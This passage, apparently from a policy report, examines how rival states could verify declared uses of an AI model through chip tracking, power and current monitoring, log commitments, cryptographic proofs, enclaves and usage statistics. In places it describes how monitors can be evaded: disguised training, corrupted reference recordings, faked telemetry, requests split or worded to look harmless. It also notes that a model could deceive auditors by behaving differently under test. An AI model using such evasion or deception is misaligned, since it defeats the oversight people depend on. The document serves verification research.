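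Smugglers can also choose countries that officers seldom visit. Exports by four American chipmakers to Armenia, a known route to Russia, were nearly twelve times as high in 2023 as in 2021. BIS made five Russia-related checks in Armenia in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers to China through front companies in South-East Asia. If the charges are true, the false declarations of buyers covered enough servers to matter to any register of AI chips.

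Export officials already apply end-use rules to AI. In January 2026 the United States set conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). The sales must comply with controls on military uses, and the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller to have a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a large amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units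 each. The rule also applies if a data centre with permitted customers later starts serving restricted ones above that threshold.

The rule makes one exception, for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. These need no licence because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. Claiming the exception means declaring an end use for AI computing, with real money at stake. An officer who visited such a data centre could count the chips and ask to see the contracts, but neither would prove that the chips were used only for recommendations.

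## Can outsiders verify what the chips were running?

An inspector needs workload attestation to tell whether a data centre's chips are running a commercial recommender system or training a frontier model. Workload attestation is evidence from hardware or sensors about which computation a set of chips carried out. A rival checking Tern's declaration would need it too. The rival would want to know that the defence ministry's machines run Tern and not something stronger, and that the declaration leaves no chips out.

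### What a complete check involves

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into parts. They adapted a framework that the IAEA uses and presented their findings to 18 specialists. They chose to track computing power rather than electricity, which has too many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up too little space.

Companies and governments first declare which large data centres they own and what they use them for. An outsider then has to establish three things:

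1. The declared uses are accurate. If a company says that certain chips trained Tern in the spring and answered customers' questions in the summer, they did.
2. Known data centres are fully accounted for. No large group of chips at a declared site spent its time on work that the declaration leaves out.
3. No hidden data centres exist, including collections of chips spread over many small sites.

Baker and colleagues add a check that declared models comply with any rules the states have agreed, though this matters less for a declaration that limits nothing. They point out that a state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so a weakness in any one part limits how well the whole system works. Inspectors in Iraq in the 1980s did the first job well but hardly attempted the third.

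Inspectors could check a developer's account of a training run by repeating parts of the run. The developer would have to hand over its model, data and code, which are its most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues propose a computer room that both states can trust. The inspecting state supplies and operates the machines, so it knows that nobody has rigged them. The host state controls the walls, the cables and the door. A lot of data can go in, and the machines rerun randomly chosen pieces of the declared work and compare the results. Only a short answer, such as "matches" or "does not match", can come out. A cheat might forge records that pass these spot checks, and researchers have yet to develop reliable tests for forgeries. Related methods could show that a given model produced a given answer.

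The second job resembles the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material. For each site and period, inspectors would calculate

computing unaccounted for = all the computing the chips did − computing in confirmed declared uses

Outsiders would have to estimate the first quantity from evidence such as the site's power use, and a cheat could avoid detection by staying within that estimate's margin of error.

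To find hidden sites, Baker and colleagues would track chips from the factory to the scrapyard and check a random sample along the way. If 1 per cent of a country's registered chips have gone to a secret data centre, an inspector who asks to see 300 chips picked at random from the register has a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, of picking at least one that is missing. Sampling can't detect the loss of chips that were never registered, so registration would have to begin at the factory. This would still not cover chips already in use, many of which have no known owner.

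All of this is meant for large operations, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of advanced chips working for several months, roughly the scale of frontier development. Suppose Tern runs on 50,000 chips. The defence ministry's 4 per cent share would be equivalent to about 2,000 of them, near the bottom of the range. A secret planning cell that used 200 would fall far below that range.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover the whole problem alone. Three depend on people, namely whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence services. The other three depend on technology inside chips, between them and around them.

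### Security features in the chip

In principle, a chip could keep the most complete record of what it ran. Two existing features would help. The first, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could log each job and sign the log with a secret key stored in the chip, producing a certificate that a model came from specific code and data. If nobody can switch the software off, an operator can't simply leave out an inconvenient certificate. The second, Confidential Computing, creates the kind of protected area where Scher and Thiergart propose that states test each other's models.

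By 2025 Nvidia, Huawei, Google and Graphcore had built or announced forms of confidential computing, and Britain's AI Security Institute had used some of them in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. Programmers have also published a limited system of workload certificates. But nobody has built a system that certifies everything a chip does and can withstand a hostile government.

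Such features have a discouraging security record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in a chip they have already sold, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. To check an American data centre this way, Beijing would also have to trust records from chips that an American company designed.

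*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most necessary for verifying a treaty, such as secure on-chip counting of operations, are the least mature. The H100 already has counters, but engineers intended them for debugging, and an operator can access them through the chip's software. A secure version might take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful.

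The same paper recommends that inspectors settle for hardware that shows when somebody has tampered with it, as the IAEA's seals do, instead of requiring a chip nobody can break into. This would suit a confidence-building measure well, because a rival that finds a broken seal would know to ask what happened.

Some designs go further and prevent a chip from running unapproved work. This would help against hidden data centres, since stolen chips would be useless in them. But a state would also have to accept hardware that a rival might find a way to switch off, which is a lot to ask when it has only offered to disclose information.

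### Devices that read the traffic between chips

Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers split them across many chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. A network tap is a separate device that copies a sample of this traffic. A trusted computer checks whether the declared job would have produced that sample. Both states can inspect the tap's design, and neither has to trust the AI chips.

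The best place for a tap is between individual chips, but manufacturers often put the parts that handle traffic between chips in the same package as the chip, so they would have to redesign some of their newest equipment to add one. Taps between servers or racks would be easier to install but would capture less of the traffic. Baker and colleagues list both the taps and the method for analysing their recordings as unsolved problems. The taps are also useless if the traffic is encrypted and the operator does not share the key.

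Scher and Thiergart doubt that the amount of data moving within a server can separate training from inference, since both divide work among chips in similar ways. They also doubt that inspectors could recognise training by the number of chips on one job. Counting chips might work for a cloud company watching its customers, but a state controls all its own jobs and could split a big one into several that look harmless. They mention a network that would hinder training by letting data pass through a model's layers in only one direction, since training has to send corrections back the other way. Such a network would probably require custom equipment, and it is unclear how easily an operator could get round it.

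*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes tapping the line that connects the data centre to the outside world. A device on the line would record when data entered or left, along with a hash of the data, a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically reconstruct the original. If a question arose later, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. Installing one device per line is far more practical than installing one per chip, but the device so far exists only as a schematic design.

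The fingerprint scheme would suit Tern's commercial data centres better than the defence ministry's site. The fingerprints would hide what the ministry's staff had asked, but their timing would still reveal the staff's working pattern, as Daley fears.

### What a power meter can rule out

Every computation uses electricity, which an inspector can measure by clamping a meter to a cable, without touching the chips. Power readings are the easiest technical evidence to collect from existing data centres. A thorough system might still need a sensor for every chip, or millions in total. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Verification would also require better ways to predict how much power a declared job should use, and sealed cases to protect the equipment.

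An inspector with a perfect meter would still face a basic uncertainty, because operations differ in how much energy they use. A given amount of electricity could mean a little expensive work or a lot of cheap work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much this matters. They write β for the largest amount of hidden work that the meter reading cannot exclude, as a fraction of the declared kind of work the machine could do at full capacity. The energy reading alone gives

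β = [h(r₁ − r₀) + e] / c

Here h is the share of capacity the declared work takes up, r₀ and r₁ are the least and most energy a declared operation might plausibly use, and c is the least energy a hidden operation might use. Uncertainty about overheads such as cooling is covered by e. Hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. This sets a second limit, and the smaller of the two applies.

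Suppose the declared work fills half of a machine's capacity, each declared operation uses between 8 and 12 units of energy, and a hidden one uses at least 8. Ignoring overheads, β is 0.5 × 4 / 8, or 25 per cent. If inspectors can rerun the declared work and narrow its energy use to between 9.8 and 10.2 units per operation, β falls to 2.5 per cent with the same meter, because they know much more precisely what it should read.

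On real Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found a worst-case β of 1.16, meaning that the meter could not rule out hidden work greater than the machine's full declared capacity. This is possible because a chip can do some kinds of operation faster than the declared kind. The worst case is one in which every uncertainty favours the cheat at once, but they also found a practical schedule that hid at least 0.41 on the same scale. β fell to 0.059 when inspectors could rerun the declared work under known conditions and the paper's other restrictions applied.

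For Tern's 50,000 chips, 5.9 per cent of capacity is about 2,950 chips. Even in the best case, inspectors could miss a secret project larger than everything the defence ministry has declared. A power meter can therefore help rule out a hidden frontier training run if inspectors can also rerun declared work, but it can't settle a dispute about a small military user.

### Keeping a civilian model in civilian buildings

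A state could also try to show where its model cannot run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed case with a second processor, which controls everything that passes between the chip and the outside world. After the chip trains a model, the second processor encrypts the model so that only approved devices can unlock and run it. If someone forces the case open, the device wipes its keys.

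If the developer had trained Tern's successor on such devices, it could give a rival a list of the approved ones, all in civilian data centres. The devices could also help confirm roughly where they are by showing that they are close to trusted landmarks. The rival would then have evidence that the model was not running on an army's servers or inside a weapon. Nobody would have to reveal the model or its users' requests. For this to be credible, both states would need to examine the design, watch the factories and take apart a sample of the finished devices.

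The guarantee would be strongest for weapons that must carry a model on board, such as a drone that may lose its radio link. It would be much weaker for a targeting cell in a headquarters, whose staff could send requests over an ordinary connection to a model that never leaves its approved civilian data centre. The proposal accepts that the device has a similar limit, since it cannot detect what people do with a result once they have it.

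It also cannot rule out copies made earlier. The developer trained the existing Tern on ordinary chips, so copies may already be anywhere. An army could also train a separate model on chips without the sealed cases. Controlling deployment alone would therefore support a claim about only one model, and the rival would still need an account of all the other chips.

Nobody has yet built the complete system. In 2025, its designers expected that strong physical security and good verification methods could take several years to develop. An early version might combine existing Confidential Computing with modified network hardware, tamper-evident seals and cameras. The designers suggest that companies might pay for much of the development, because the same equipment would protect their models from theft.

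### What experiments found in 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) said that nobody had systematically tested whether software could recognise training that an operator was trying to disguise, and it found no published figures for false alarms from power monitoring. Researchers have since run such tests and published such figures.

Outside checks rely on physical differences between training and inference. To learn from a piece of text, a model has to process it, work backwards to calculate corrections, and then update its internal numbers. This takes about three times as much computing as inference on the same text, and the repeated cycle leaves a pattern in the chips' power use.

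*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) looks for the pattern in readings that chips report about themselves. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) instead measures the current in a chip's supply cable. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses a similar probe to check whether a chip is doing its declared work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether a power meter for a whole building would be enough.

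| Experiment | Measurements | Main result | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings, such as power and temperature, once a second. 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. | 98.2% accuracy in telling training from everything else | 43–87% detected for the hardest disguises, when new to the software. At least 99.6% when training used several chips. |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current, 10 million times a second. 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of five seconds each, on one H200. | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | At least 99% detected for three disguises. 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule. |
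| Kimpson | Supply current, about 200,000 times a second. 23.4 hours on one H200. | One alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | All 188 hidden episodes found, after a median of 3 seconds |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power use of a simulated data centre | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected in five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate | The strongest disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but at least 87% of such runs were caught within a day. |

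Rahman and Tajdari have the broadest evidence. Their software also worked on types of chip that were not in its training data, with an accuracy above 99 per cent. They improved it over five rounds, inventing new disguises and then training the software to recognise them. After that training it detected those disguises every time, so the figures of 43 to 87 per cent are for disguises it had not yet been trained on. They designed these with knowledge of how the previous version worked, which a foreign intelligence service might also have. The result for several chips is the most relevant to frontier models, because they are never trained on a single chip.

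All of this assumes the readings are genuine. The operator's own software collects them, so the operator could fake readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need a protected way to read the counters, a secure channel to carry the readings, and proof that nobody had altered the monitoring software. Chips do not yet provide these to the standard rival states would require, though the experiment gives engineers a good reason to develop them.

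False alarms are another problem at this scale. The software misclassified about 3 per cent of the periods without training as training. A day has 2,880 half-minute periods, so if the errors were spread evenly, one chip doing no training would produce about 88 false alarms a day. Inspectors could demand stronger or more persistent evidence before acting, but they would then detect less of the training that did occur.

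Gargiulo and Kulp avoid the forgery problem because the inspector owns the probe. The disguises they tested also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The 98 per cent figure for the fourth disguise deserves some caution, since they added the rule specifically to catch it and another disguise might need another rule. They tested 17 models and 25 non-AI programs, but only one chip, and an inspector would need regular access to a site with tens of thousands of them.

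### An alarm for anything undeclared

Kimpson's method is closer to what a declaration of use requires. The other experiments give software examples of forbidden work and rely on it to recognise forbidden work it has not seen. Kimpson recorded the current only during declared work, which was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The monitor raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. Although it had been given no examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, including disguised training.

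Kimpson placed the 188 hidden episodes, which lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, inside stretches of declared inference. Finding all of them is a strong result. The single false alarm is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chip was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours and spent less than half an hour on declared inference. There were no false alarms during that half hour, but this is statistically compatible with a rate as high as six an hour.

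The method depends completely on the reference recordings. If inspectors forget to record a kind of declared work, the failure is usually obvious. When idle periods were missing from the reference, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip sat idle.

A corrupted reference is more dangerous. If the operator runs training while the inspectors are recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal. It then misses hidden training and raises no alarms on declared work, so it seems to the inspectors to be working perfectly. An honest mistake can have the same effect. Kimpson used one set of recordings to show the monitor what declared work looked like and another to set the alarm threshold. When the second set included idle periods and the first did not, the threshold ended up so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

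Inspectors can test for a corrupted reference by running some training themselves and checking whether the monitor detects it. This test exposed the monitor that had missed all 188 episodes. It would not expose every corrupted reference, because a monitor may still detect openly run training after it has stopped detecting a disguised version. Kimpson compares the problem to checking nuclear warheads against a template. An inspector can measure whether two warheads match, but first has to be sure that the template came from a real warhead.

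For Tern, somebody would have to supervise the recordings at every kind of site and repeat them on several days, because a short reference from one day rejected 29 per cent of the same declared work on other days. Kimpson also used a single model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards. Tern's 40,000 business customers would produce far more varied work, and no experiment has shown whether a reference could cover it all without becoming so broad that it also accepted training.

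### Harmless work that looks like training

A single meter outside a data centre would be much less intrusive than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again about once a second. The building's power use rises and falls with each cycle. Kimpson and colleagues found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect these cycles, even if their speed drifted.

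Long training runs are also harder to hide, because a disguise that works for five minutes has to keep working for the weeks or months that a frontier run takes. The strongest disguise found needed 93 per cent more computing to train a small model equally well, which would be enormously expensive at frontier scale if the same ratio held. Still, 13 per cent of the runs that used it escaped detection for a whole day, and some of those would probably have escaped this test indefinitely.

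These results come from simulated data, because companies keep measurements of real facilities private. The training simulation draws on published measurements, but the researchers had to build the inference simulation themselves and have not checked it against a real data centre. The real false-alarm rates could therefore be quite different.

The meter also detects a rhythm that is not unique to training. The researchers tested five non-training loads, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle, requests for answers that arrived in regular bursts, and an ordinary power controller. They gave the inspector more elaborate software than the basic detector, with three methods for deciding whether a load was training. All three methods classified each of the five loads as training in at least 97 per cent of the recordings.

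A false alarm could do real harm between rivals. Suppose Tern's health ministry processes its hospital schedules in regular batches every night. A foreign government watching the meter might conclude that the site was secretly training a model and demand access. The ministry would refuse because the site holds patients' records, and refusing would make it look guilty. Inspectors could keep a list of harmless patterns for each building, as astronomers do for interference in their instruments. But they would need access to the building to make the list, and a cheat who knew the list could imitate a pattern on it.

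### A hospital and a targeting cell look the same

These experiments can distinguish training from inference, but not inference for a hospital from inference for a targeting cell, because only the requests and the use of the answers would differ. Baker and colleagues consider this sort of classification too coarse to complete any of their checks by itself. Kimpson's monitor is stricter, but its alarm means only that the work did not resemble the recordings. If the recordings include a model answering questions, questions about enemy vehicles could pass as easily as questions about hospital beds.

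The technical evidence is therefore much more useful for some rows of Tern's table than for others. It could help show that the commercial data centres were serving customers and not secretly training a successor. It could also support the developer's claim that its researchers used about 9 per cent of the computing time, since much of their work would be training. With certificates from secure chips, it might one day show that the defence ministry's machines ran only Tern. But if the ministry's officers stopped using Tern to translate documents and started using it to choose targets, the machines would still be running only Tern, and their power use would give an inspector no reason to suspect the change.

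## Can outsiders verify who used a model and for what?

Suppose an officer at the defence ministry asks Tern to translate the manual of a foreign radar. The ministry has declared translation as a use, so the request looks fine. But if a colleague then uses the translation to decide which part of the radar to bomb, the end use is targeting. A power meter would show nothing unusual in either case. To tell the two uses apart, a rival needs evidence about the request, the account that sent it and the people who read the answer.

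This evidence forms a chain, and a break anywhere in it leaves the purpose unproved.

| What the rival must establish | Possible evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The log is intact | A fingerprint of each day's records | The operator never logged the request |
| The declared model gave the answer | A proof, or a rerun of the computation | The operator used an altered copy |
| The log has the right customer | Identity papers, contracts, payments | A thief, reseller or front company used the account |
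| The request had a declared purpose | Software or a person reads the request | The wording is innocent, or the user split a job into harmless pieces |
| The answer served that purpose | Staff, documents, visible events | Somebody passed the answer to another office |

### An intact log

A developer can commit to its log without showing it to anyone. Every night it computes a hash of each request and answer, the same kind of fingerprint that a device on a data centre's outside line could record. It combines these hashes in pairs, and keeps pairing the results until a single hash covers the whole day. It gives that hash to the rival. If the rival later asks for a particular record, the developer must produce one that matches the hash, which it can't do if it has changed or deleted the original.

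Log commitments take very few resources, but they protect only what somebody logged and kept. Commercial practice is also making logs harder for an auditor to reach. With its Fable 5 model, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, overriding earlier promises to some customers that it would keep nothing, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Many companies in regulated industries found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) offers them an alternative, in which the records stay in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software still scans the traffic for serious misuse, but it sends any alerts to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them. OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack.

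This protects a bank's privacy, but an auditor would have to ask each customer for its records. If Tern's developer adopted the same arrangement, the defence ministry would hold the only log of its own requests. Once the 30-day retention period ended, the rival might have a good fingerprint but no records to compare with it.

### Which model answered

The ministry might have fine-tuned its copy of Tern on old strike reports, or replaced it with a stronger model, and left the name in the log unchanged. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars ran software that behaved differently during emissions tests. An AI system could deceive its auditors in the same way.

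The strictest remedy is a zero-knowledge proof. The developer first commits to Tern's internal numbers. It can then prove mathematically that this exact model produced a given answer, and the auditor can check the proof without seeing the model. But such a proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much computation as producing the answer, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an overhead of up to 15 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, an answer of 500 tokens would take about five days.

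Several teams have therefore settled for checking a small random part of the work. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an auditor poses as an ordinary customer, sends requests and then demands proofs for the answers. The developer can't behave well only during tests, because it doesn't know which customer is the auditor. In a scheme from Anchuri and colleagues, the developer commits to all the intermediate numbers in a computation, then reveals those on a few random paths from the answer back to the request. The auditor checks that each number follows from the ones before it.

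Other schemes rely on a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip. Rival states might also use enclaves to test each other's models. Jin and colleagues divide a computation into blocks and rerun a random few inside the enclave, so the enclave never has to hold the whole model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) puts an entire small model in the enclave, which issues a signed certificate linking the model to its test results and later to its answers.

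| Method | Reported cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Full zero-knowledge audit (Scaramuzza and colleagues) | 1,000 times the computation or more for such proofs in general | Small models for tables of data, and MobileNet-v2, a compact image classifier |
| Proofs for a few random requests (Guo and colleagues) | About 1% of the service's capacity | Language models of two common designs |
| Random paths through a computation (Anchuri and colleagues) | Milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full proof | An image classifier and Llama-2-7B, with 7 billion parameters |
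| Whole model in an enclave (Schnabl and colleagues) | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an ordinary AI chip | Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters |

None of these teams reports a test on a frontier model. Enclaves should become cheaper to use. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, which ran on general-purpose processors, cost nearly fifty times as much as ordinary use, but they expect a version on AI chips to cost perhaps five times as much. Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of only about 20 per cent for the enclave built into the H100.

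Governments have some practical experience with enclaves, though on an even smaller scale. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the British trial with Anthropic and OpenMined. The enclave let the British institute keep its test questions secret and Anthropic keep its model secret, and it certified that it had run only code that both had approved. The test itself took less than two hours, but it used GPT-2, a 2019 model, and questions that were already public.

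The cheap methods assume a cheat who is much less determined than a state, which is probably a harder problem to solve than cost. Guo and colleagues consider a company that secretly serves a cheaper model to save money, and they assume it cheats on at least 10 per cent of requests. A general staff might misuse Tern only once in 10,000 requests and be willing to pay extra to hide it. Guo and colleagues' method also requires an auditor who can pass for a customer, but no defence ministry will give a foreigner an account on its separate network. The random-path method is meant to catch a model that behaves very differently from the declared one, so a lightly fine-tuned Tern might pass.

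### Who the customer is

A provider can usually identify a business customer from its contract and payments, and asks for more information before granting access to its strongest models. Since 2025 OpenAI has required some organisations to show a government identity document before they can use certain models through its API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests. Forrester reported that Anthropic initially restricted Mythos 5, which is more tightly controlled than Fable 5, to partners in its Glasswing security project, the US government and approved biology researchers. A list like that is close to the first line of Tern's declaration, though Beijing would want to know who in the US government had access.

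Cloud companies that sell access to models, or rent out the chips to run them, can check their customers too. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. But several kinds of user can escape such checks:

- **Customers of resellers.** The provider sees only the reseller's account. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, partly through services that resell access.
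- **Front companies.** These have genuine registration papers and bank accounts, so they can pass an identity check, much as a front company can sign an end-user certificate for servers.
- **Thieves.** Anthropic has found misuse through business customers' stolen credentials, which it says are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.
- **Staff at classified sites.** In 2024 Microsoft installed GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies on a network cut off from the internet. Logs on such a network are useless to an outsider who can't enter it.
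- **Anyone with an openly released model.** The user downloads the model and runs it privately. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Meta's Llama into a military chatbot, although Meta's terms forbade military use. Outsiders knew about it because the researchers had published a paper.

Companies designed these checks to protect themselves from dishonest customers, but a rival state worries that the company and the company's government will deceive it together. An American intelligence agency could ask Tern's developer to open an account in the name of a logistics firm. The account would pass the developer's identity checks even though the declaration was false. To catch this, an auditor would have to trace a sample of customers independently, for instance by visiting their offices. That might be feasible for a few hundred of Tern's 40,000 businesses,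 but a sample of that size would almost certainly miss a single false account.

### Summaries of what people ask

Developers already publish statistics on what people do with their models, and employees don't have to read individual conversations to produce them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the best-documented system, Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. A researcher writes questions, such as "what task is the user working on?", and Claude answers them for every conversation in a random sample. Software groups similar answers and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. Claude then writes a short description of each remaining group. The researcher sees only the descriptions and the counts.

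AI companies' studies of how their models are used can be quite detailed. The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026) found that personal use made up about 35 per cent of conversations with the company's chat and office products on weekdays and just under 50 per cent at weekends. The most common outputs were explanations (17 per cent), documents and reports (15 per cent) and guidance (11 per cent). Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), published in November, analysed 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7 per cent of the Claude sessions and 48.1 per cent of those in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). A similar study that OpenAI published with academic economists in September 2025 found that more than 70 per cent of messages on ChatGPT's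 consumer plans were unrelated to work.

These studies are weakest on the customers who matter most to a rival. OpenAI's study left out business plans, and Anthropic's research sessions came from consumer accounts. The June index includes API traffic, much of it from businesses, but only traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, so it omits customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. A classified installation would not appear in any of these studies.

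Even for the customers a study covers, it is often hard to tell from an output what it is for. The June index found that 42 per cent of translation was for work and 44 per cent was personal. Software that has to guess whether a translation is for somebody's job will have much more trouble guessing whether a translated radar manual is for repairs or for an air raid.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) is the closest thing so far to an outside audit of AI use. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and could publish whatever they found. But Anthropic drew the samples, ran the software and checked the results before handing them over. None of the data came from its Team, Enterprise or API customers.

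The pilot revealed several problems that would be worse between rival states. Anthropic edited or removed groups that described how users had got round its safeguards. This affected between 3.0 and 4.3 per cent of the conversations in each study, about the same share as Tern's entire defence ministry accounts for. Anthropic also dropped one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading descriptions. Nobody outside could have confirmed this by reading the conversations. The software's instructions also encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour plainly, and Anthropic warns that the descriptions sometimes assume the worst. A hostile parliament might be less willing than a researcher to allow for that.

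The privacy rules are an even more basic obstacle. A rival wants to see what a particular organisation does with the model, but Anthropic counts it as a harm if anybody can link an identifiable organisation to a non-public activity. Privacy testers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. Anthropic also plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users a group needs to be included in the statistics. This minimum is meant to hide small groups, so a single defence ministry with a few accounts would not appear.

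Outsiders could instead run their own program on the records, with the owner's approval. Beers and Toner describe how researchers did this in 2023 at Dailymotion, a French video platform, to see whether its algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. They developed the program on mock data, Dailymotion approved it, and they learned that the algorithm did not favour such videos, without seeing the underlying data. A rival could send a program to count the requests of each kind in Tern's logs. But Dailymotion could refuse any question, and a defence ministry would probably refuse many. OpenMined was still working on ways to stop an owner from deleting logs or substituting another model.

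Developers also publish reports on misuse, which name groups and purposes. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security company, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Such reports are valuable because they come from investigations of whole accounts. But they include only what a developer has noticed and chosen to publish. They also cover only breaches of the developer's rules, so a government's military use that the developer had agreed to would not appear.

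### How many requests to check

An auditor who can draw requests at random from a committed log needs to examine only a small part of it. If 1 request in 10,000 is of an undeclared kind, a sample of 30,000 has a chance of 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, of including at least one. That chance is almost the same whether the log holds a million requests or a billion. The same arithmetic applies to random checks of registered chips. To stop either side from controlling the selection, each government could contribute a secret number after the developer has committed to the log, and the two numbers together would determine the sample.

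The auditor should sample each user's requests separately. If the defence ministry sends 4 per cent of Tern's requests, and 1 in 10,000 of the ministry's requests is about targets, then those requests are only 1 in 250,000 of all Tern's requests. A sample from the whole log would have to include about 750,000 requests to give the same 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

Even an expensive enclave could process a sample of 30,000 requests. At 2,000 tokens each, the sample would total 60 million tokens and cost about $3,500 at the prototype's price, though only with a small model.

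The discussion so far assumes that the auditor recognises an undeclared request on sight. In practice, software would sort the requests and make some mistakes. The table uses invented error rates to show the average results for a sample of 30,000 requests, three of them undeclared.

| Software | Undeclared requests flagged | Declared requests flagged by mistake | Chance of flagging at least one undeclared request |
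|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 3 | 0 | 95% |
| Misses 20% of undeclared requests | 2.4 | 0 | 91% |
| Misses 20%, and wrongly flags 0.01% of declared ones | 2.4 | 3 | 91% |
| Misses 20%, and wrongly flags 1% of declared ones | 2.4 | 300 | 91% |

The auditor can fairly easily make up for the missed requests by increasing the sample to about 37,500, which would restore the 95 per cent chance. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of requests, somebody would have to read about 300 of the ministry's private requests, each over the ministry's objection, to find the two or three that mattered.

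The auditor couldn't avoid this just by counting the flags. An honest ministry would produce about 300 flags and a cheating one about 302, but chance alone would often shift the total by 17 or more. To tell the two apart reliably from the totals, the auditor would need to sample roughly 17 million requests and know the software's false-alarm rate almost exactly.

These calculations treat the software's mistakes as random. An officer who knew how the software worked could word every request to look like ordinary translation, and a larger sample would not help. Splitting a job into pieces would have a similar effect. Anthropic says that checking each interaction separately is not enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse, which can extend over many sessions and accounts. An auditor could instead sample a whole week of one account's work, but this would expose far more of what the ministry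 was doing.

Sampling the log cannot reveal how an unlogged copy of the model is used. If the ministry runs a second copy of Tern that records nothing, the auditor will find none of its requests, whether they check 30,000 records or 30 million.

### What people can reveal

If a ministry uses a model to translate a radar manual, someone there knows what the translation was for. Whistleblowers, interviews and spies can therefore uncover that purpose, which sensors and logs can't. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower schemes and interviews relatively simple, because both have precedents and neither needs new technology. They are unsure how well either would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

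Staff have already revealed military uses of AI. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's software helped the Pentagon analyse drone video, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In April 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The army replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence. The officers' account gave outsiders detailed evidence of how the system was used but didn't settle the dispute.

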